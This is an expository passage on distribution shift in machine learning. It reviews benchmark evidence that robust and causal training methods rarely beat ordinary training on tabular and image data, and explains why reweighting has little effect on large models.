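Many of the experiments described so far simulated a shift or used only a few datasets. Wang and colleagues ran a much larger test on natural shifts in tabular data, where each row describes a person or a case. The August 2025 version of their study covers eight datasets, 172 pairs of training and test distributions, 45 methods and 90,000 configurations (methods with particular tuning settings). Robust methods were no more accurate than ordinary ones. The type of model and how it was tuned mattered more than the robustness set or its radius. The November 2024 version, with five datasets and 60,000 configurations, had the same result.

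The choice of set can still matter. Robust methods' performance varied a lot with the type of shift, and both Wen and Yang's generative set and Freni and colleagues' robust forests beat ordinary training on most of their real test sets. But a modeller who knows nothing about the coming shift has little reason to expect better accuracy from replacing ERM with worst-case training over a ball.

*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) includes scores on the worst-served group of cases for models that had no robust training. On a dataset about online shoppers, a standard neural network scored 50.1, XGBoost (an ensemble of decision trees) 55.4 and TabDPT, a pretrained model for tables, 58.1. On a banking dataset the order changed, and the neural network scored 42.0 while XGBoost scored 33.9. These gaps of about eight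 points show the influence of the model type.

### Splitting a loss of accuracy into two kinds of shift

To establish that Y|X shifts dominate, as Wang and colleagues report, one has to divide a model's loss of accuracy between the two kinds of shift. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, describe a way to do this. Let $R_P(x)$ be the model's expected loss on training cases with inputs $x$, and $R_Q(x)$ its expected loss on target cases with the same inputs. Comparing the two makes sense only for inputs that occur in both places. Cai and colleagues therefore define a shared distribution $S$ with density

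$$s(x)\ \propto\ \frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)},$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the densities of the inputs in training and in the target. This density is high only where both of the others are. The change in loss is then

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]-\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P]}_{\text{covariate shift, }P\to S}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q-R_P]}_{Y\mid X\text{ shift}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]}_{\text{covariate shift, }S\to Q}.$$

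For example, suppose half of the training hospital's patients are under 40 and half are between 40 and 80. At the target hospital, half are between 40 and 80 and half are over 80. Only patients between 40 and 80 occur at both hospitals, so $S$ contains only that group.

| Age group | Error at the training hospital | Error at the target hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 5% | no patients |
| 40 to 80 | 15% | 18% |
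| Over 80 | no patients | 36% |

The model's overall error rises from 10% to 27%. Of these 17 percentage points, 5 (15 − 10) come from losing the young patients, who were easy to predict, 3 (18 − 15) come from the Y|X shift in the middle group, and 9 (27 − 18) come from the unfamiliar older patients.

With many inputs, nobody can compute the densities directly, so Cai and colleagues train a classifier to distinguish training cases from target cases. If the two samples are the same size, they weight each training case in proportion to the classifier's probability that it came from the target sample, and each target case in proportion to the probability that it came from the training sample. This requires some labelled target cases, but fewer than training a new model would.

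Each term suggests a different remedy. In one of the paper's examples, a model trained on data from West Virginia to predict whether people are employed is 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. If Maryland has more of the kinds of people for whom the model already predicted poorly, reweighting the West Virginian data may help. If people with the same recorded characteristics have different chances of employment in Maryland, the modeller needs new labels or additional inputs. If the errors occur among people whom the West Virginian data hardly cover, the modeller should collect data on them.

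The split has limits. In the hospital example, the 9 points count as covariate shift, although nobody can know whether patients over 80 would have had the same outcomes at the training hospital. Also, the Y|X term measures the change in one model's average loss, so it is zero if the shift makes some patients harder to predict and others easier by the same amount.

### Shifts between American states

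*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied this split to 7,650 pairs of American states, compared with 169 in the 2023 version of the study by Wang and colleagues. The 2024 paper used census data to predict whether people earn more than $50,000, whether they have moved in the past year and whether they have public health insurance. With XGBoost as the model, the shifts between states were mainly Y|X shifts.

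They compared ordinary models and five DRO methods, including KL, chi-squared, Wasserstein and CVaR balls, with a method that writes each person's record as text, uses a language model to convert the text into a list of numbers (an embedding), and trains a small neural network on the embeddings. The idea is that the language model's general knowledge may partly make up for variables the census omits.

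Zeng and colleagues counted how often each method came first, leaving out pairs in which the best method led by one point or less. The network trained on embeddings beat every method trained on the original table, including all five DRO methods, in 85% of the remaining pairs for income and 78% for moving house. It did so in only 45% for health insurance, where tree ensembles were often better.

Training the network a little further on 32 labelled people from the target state raised these figures to 86%, 86% and 56%. For health insurance, the extra training improved the F1 score, a measure of classification quality, by 1.2 points on average and by 5.4 points in the 500 pairs with the largest Y|X shifts. The target labels contain information about how the outcome has changed, which a ball lacks, whatever its radius.

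### Causal features on sixteen tasks

Structured methods have done no better on tabular data. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) studied 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task, Nastl and Hardt trained models in some environments, then tested them in those environments and in a new one. Fourteen of the tasks come from TableShift, a benchmark that Gardner, Popovic and Schmidt (2023) introduced in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*.

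Nastl and Hardt used published research and expert advice to sort the inputs of each task. They called an input causal if it almost certainly affects the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects it. The wider set of "arguably causal" inputs also includes those whose relation to the outcome is uncertain or runs both ways. Inputs that the outcome affects are anti-causal. For diabetes, the 4 causal inputs are education, past smoking, sex and marital status. The 17 arguably causal inputs include obesity and exercise, which influence diabetes but also change after a diagnosis. High blood pressure is one of 6 anti-causal inputs.

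In all 16 tasks, models that used every input were the most accurate in both the training environments and the new one, within statistical error. Models that used the arguably causal inputs did at least as well as those that used only the causal inputs. In 7 tasks, the causal inputs contained so little information that models using only them mostly predicted the more common label. For length of stay in intensive care, only 5 of 7,491 inputs qualified as causal.

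Causal models started from a lower accuracy and were not more stable in the new environment. The loss in accuracy was significantly larger with causal inputs than with all inputs in 7 tasks, and smaller only for hospital mortality, where the causal model predicted the majority label. Stability alone is of little value, because a model that predicts the same label for everyone can easily have a stable accuracy.

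In all five tasks that had anti-causal inputs, adding them improved accuracy in the new environment. This agrees with the linear theory, in which a sign of the outcome is useful as long as its relation to the outcome doesn't change too much. For example, high blood pressure can remain a sign of diabetes in a new population.

Nastl and Hardt also tried five causal training methods, including IRM and REx, on the eight tasks with enough training environments. None improved on standard models trained on the arguably causal inputs. Algorithms that search for causes in the data also performed poorly. Invariant causal prediction found causes in only one of six tasks. The PC algorithm classified the number of weeks worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, although it is more plausibly a result.

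Nastl and Hardt checked whether mistakes in sorting inputs as causal or not could explain the results by dropping causal inputs one at a time, adding others and testing 500 random sets of inputs per task. The exception was a task predicting whether a student answers a question correctly, where models did better in the new environment without the input that identifies the skill being tested. That skill clearly affects the answer, so this exception doesn't favour causal inputs either. Nastl and Hardt don't explain it.

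### What the causal tests leave open

These results don't contradict the theory of causal shift sets. In the earlier hospital example, the causal predictor became more accurate than ERM only when the shift was more than twice as large as at either training hospital. Nastl and Hardt found the same pattern in their simulations. They accept the theorem but doubt that real tabular data meet its conditions, that the inputs include every direct cause and that the outcome's mechanism stays the same. A missing cause whose distribution changes can produce the Y|X shifts that Zeng and colleagues observed.

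The study is good evidence against discarding non-causal inputs by default. It did not test anchor regression or DRIG, which keep those inputs and protect against shifts of limited strength, so it is not evidence about either method.

Nastl and Hardt offer a possible reason why using all inputs works so well. They suggest that if every environment is a reweighting of the others, the best classifier for one is the best for all. This is true when the weights depend only on the inputs, but it can fail when the weights also depend on the outcome. Suppose 60% of patients with certain records have long stays. Doubling the weight of the short stays reduces that share to 43%, and the best prediction changes from long to short.

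Many Y|X shifts are too weak to change which label is most likely. If the share of long stays falls from 90% to 60%, "long" is still the best prediction, although it is wrong four times as often. The accuracy of the best possible classifier falls a great deal, but no robust method could have chosen a better label. Causal methods can help more when the shift makes a different label more likely.

Nastl and Hardt mention two tasks where other research suggests that causal methods do help: predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospitals, and predicting hospital deaths after a change in the clinical information system. They argue that proponents of these methods now need to provide more real datasets of this kind.

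Newer results are mixed. *CAFE* (2026) uses approximate causal structure to guide a program that builds new inputs from existing ones. On census data, the resulting models kept 91.4% to 95.2% of their original performance when moved from California to Texas or Ohio, or from 2014 to 2018. Inputs from a competing program that relies on correlations did worse than the raw inputs in two of the three shifts. This suggests that inputs built from correlations can do harm, but the share of performance kept measures stability and has the weakness already described.

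*Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) takes a stricter approach and gives its model only the direct causes of the outcome. After training on patients aged 75 or younger, the model had high accuracy on patients aged 76 or older. No KL or chi-squared ball contains this shift, because the test ages never occur in training. But the split is by age, so it mainly tests robustness to a change in the inputs.

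*LimiX* (2025) describes a pretrained model for tables that took the top ranks on ten TableShift datasets, both with and without a shift. The paper attributes this to the causal data used in pretraining. A simpler possible explanation is that models that are accurate without a shift tend to stay accurate with one. Gardner and colleagues compared 19 types of model, including DRO, group DRO and IRM, and found that accuracy in the training environment and the change in label frequencies together explained 99% of the variation in accuracy in the new environment.

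### Causal knowledge with a few target labels

In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) give two reasons why methods based on stable relations often lose to ERM on realistic benchmarks. The training environments usually don't identify which inputs have a stable relation to the outcome. Even when they do, the stable inputs may be weak predictors in the target environment. Kostin and colleagues ask whether a few labelled target cases can help with both problems.

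In one example, a model predicts skin cancer from two causes and two groups of symptoms. The target population has different skin tones, which changes how one group of symptoms appears. The modeller doesn't know whether the other group has changed, so there are two candidate models, one using only the causes and one that also uses the symptoms that may have changed. The modeller can fit both on plentiful training data and use the target labels only to choose between them.

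The choice is feasible if the candidates' errors on the target differ enough. For linear regression with $K$ candidates and $n$ target labels, Kostin and colleagues prove that a gap in squared error of order $(\log K)/n$ is enough if the training sample is large and the shift in the inputs is limited. When the gap is smaller, no algorithm can reliably match the better candidate. Their method combines the candidates and repeatedly discards those that the target data rule out. Plain cross-validation may need a gap of order $1/\sqrt n$. With 100 target labels, and ignoring constants, a gap of about 0.01 is enough for their method, while cross-validation may need about 0.1.

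Large structural shifts lead to large gaps, so causal knowledge helps most when the target differs greatly from the training data. Success here means low error on one known target, and Kostin and colleagues warn that protecting against a worst-case target can raise that error.

### Image benchmarks and the choice of tuning data

The best-known comparison on images is DomainBed, from Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). They trained 45,900 networks using nine methods on seven datasets. In each run they hid one environment, such as cartoons or sketches, and trained on the others. They gave every method the same network architectures, the same data augmentation (random changes to the training images, such as crops and flips) and the same number of tuning attempts.

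They also compared three ways of choosing the tuning settings: using held-out images from the training environments, leaving out each whole training environment in turn, and using images from the test environment. The last option is not available in practice, because the modeller is not supposed to have those images. The table gives average test accuracies in per cent.

| Data used for tuning | ERM: all datasets, Colored MNIST | Group DRO: all datasets, Colored MNIST | IRM: all datasets, Colored MNIST |
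|---|---|---|---|
| Training environments | 67.0, 52.0 | 65.5, 52.0 | 66.0, 51.8 |
| Left-out training environments | 63.8, 34.2 | 61.8, 32.2 | 62.9, 36.3 |
| Test environment | 68.9, 58.5 | 68.4, 61.2 | 69.2, 70.2 |

No method averaged more than one point above ERM over the seven datasets under any tuning rule. Group DRO averaged 1.5 points below ERM when tuned on the training environments, and three quarters of that gap came from one dataset, DomainNet.

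On Colored MNIST, IRM is no better than ERM when tuned on the training environments, but almost 12 points better when tuned on the test environment. In the training environments, colour predicts the label, so a network that relies on colour gets high validation accuracy. A strong IRM penalty lowers that accuracy. Because settings are usually chosen by validation accuracy, the ones that would work after the colours reverse are not selected.

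The same problem affects neighbourhood sets, since tuning on data without a shift favours a radius near zero. Nastl and Hardt also selected models by their accuracy in the training environments. Such results show what a modeller without target data can expect, but not whether some setting of the method would have worked.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. This seems right for practical purposes, since a hospital can't choose a radius using test data it doesn't have.

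The DRO methods didn't stand out even when Zeng and colleagues tuned every method on 32 labelled people from the target state. If the true accuracy is 75%, an estimate from 32 people has a standard error of about 8 points, so this tuning can detect only large differences. When 64 labels were available, training the network further on half of them worked much better on two of the three tasks than using them all for tuning. The improvement on the income task was marginal.

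Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also question the image datasets themselves, since anyone who wanted to classify cartoons would simply label a few. They note that in every dataset except Colored MNIST, the environment changes how the images look but probably not how the images relate to labels. IRM and REx are meant for misleading correlations that change between environments, and only Colored MNIST, of the seven datasets, was built to have such a correlation. ERM's strong average is therefore mostly evidence about covariate shift, whereas the tabular studies are mostly about Y|X shift.

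*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) also objects that researchers usually start from networks pretrained on large image collections, which may already contain information about the supposedly unseen environment. This could make every method look more robust than it is and hide differences between methods.

*ODP-Bench* (2025) nevertheless states that no current algorithm has shown a significant improvement over ERM in experiments. That is a fair summary of the large benchmarks, but too strong as a general claim. Sagawa and colleagues, for example, improved on ERM with group DRO in a setting where they knew which groups were at risk.

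### Why reweighting may change little in a large network

Divergence balls and group DRO both work by giving some training examples more weight. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) shows that the weights may not affect the final result in models large enough to fit every example.

The simplest case is a linear model with more coefficients than training examples, trained with half the squared error as its loss. At step $t$, gradient descent changes the coefficients $\theta$ to

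$$\theta^{(t+1)}=\theta^{(t)}-\eta\sum_{i=1}^n q_i^{(t)}\big(\theta^{(t)\top}x_i-y_i\big)\,x_i,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $q_i^{(t)}$ is the current weight of example $i$. Every step adds multiples of the training inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ to the coefficients, so the total change is always a weighted sum of those inputs. If no input is a combination of the others, only one such sum fits all the examples exactly. Training that brings every error to zero must end there, whatever weights it used on the way.

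For example, suppose two patients have the inputs $(1,0,1)$ and $(0,1,1)$, and both stay for three days. Starting from zero, training can only reach coefficients of the form $a(1,0,1)+b(0,1,1)$. These fit both patients only when $a=b=1$, which gives $(1,1,2)$. Giving the second patient a hundred times as much weight changes the path training takes, but it still ends at $(1,1,2)$. The coefficients $(0,0,3)$ would also fit both patients, but training never reaches them from zero.

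Zhai and colleagues prove a similar result for very wide neural networks trained with squared loss, as long as each example's weight settles at a positive value. For linear classifiers trained with logistic loss, every such reweighting leads to the same decision boundary, the one that stays as far as possible from the nearest training example. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, had already analysed fixed weights, after other researchers noticed that the effect of weights fades during training.

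The argument for linear models with squared loss extends to REx. REx's variance penalty depends on the coefficients only through the losses on the training examples, so each step still adds multiples of the training inputs to the coefficients. If training fits every example, the loss is zero in every environment, the penalty is also zero, and the model is the same as ERM's. Using environments to define the set therefore does not avoid the problem. The theorem does not cover Wasserstein balls, because they move the inputs instead of reweighting the examples.

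Regularisation helps only if it is strong enough to worsen the fit to the training data. For wide networks with squared loss, Zhai and colleagues prove that if the training loss falls below $\epsilon$, the regularised model's predictions differ from those of unregularised ERM by at most a constant times $\sqrt\epsilon$, plus an error that vanishes as the network gets wider. Consistent with this, Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO needed a strong penalty or early stopping.

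Another remedy is to change the loss function. In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, Wang (2021) attributes the failure of importance weighting to losses with exponential tails, such as the logistic loss, rather than to the size of the network. For a correctly classified example with a large margin $m$, a measure of the model's confidence, the logistic loss is about $e^{-m}$. Doubling the example's weight gives $2e^{-m}=e^{-(m-\log2)}$, which has the same effect as reducing the margin by 0.69. This reduction becomes negligible as margins grow into the hundreds during training. With a polynomial tail such as $1/m$, doubling the weight has the same effect as halving the margin, which matters however large the margin is. In Wang's experiments, a reweighted loss with a polynomial tail improved test accuracy by up to 9% over the reweighted standard loss.

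The theorems assume linear models or extremely wide networks, trained for a very long time. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that early stopping lets robust methods beat ERM on some easier tasks. The theorems explain the image results better than the tabular ones. Two people with identical census records can have different incomes, so no model that uses only those records can fit both. On such data the weights can still affect the model, so the lack of improvement needs another explanation, such as Hu and colleagues' equivalence for classification or a ball that doesn't match the real shift.

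### Average accuracy and worst-case guarantees

Suppose ERM has 10% error at nine hospitals and 40% at a tenth, while a robust model has 15% error at all ten. ERM's average error is 13%, so a benchmark that reports averages ranks it first. A hospital group that cannot tolerate 40% error anywhere would still choose the robust model. A certificate that bounds the robust model's error at 20% is consistent with all of these results.

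No test result can refute the inequality behind a certificate. If the robust model had an error of 30% at an eleventh hospital, we would learn that either this hospital lies outside the robustness set or the modeller estimated the certificate badly from limited data. A benchmark can therefore test whether real shifts fall inside a given set, but only if it reports the certificate alongside the error in each environment. Average accuracy is suitable for testing the separate claim that robust training makes predictions worse on the shifts that usually occur.

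An average can also hide a failure in one environment. DomainBed's 52% for ERM on Colored MNIST is the mean over three hidden environments, and could come from accuracies of, for example, 73%, 72% and 11%. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that standard methods do well in the two environments where colour has its usual relation to the label and badly in the one where the relation is reversed. The gap between the worst and the median accuracy remained large when another environment with the usual relation was added, whereas adding one with a reversed relation made it much smaller. The models could then learn in training that colour is unreliable.

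Reporting accuracy in the worst environment is more informative about robustness, but it still depends on which environments the benchmark includes. If one hospital in twenty has a damaging shift, a benchmark of ten randomly chosen hospitals has a 60% chance of including no hospital with such a shift.
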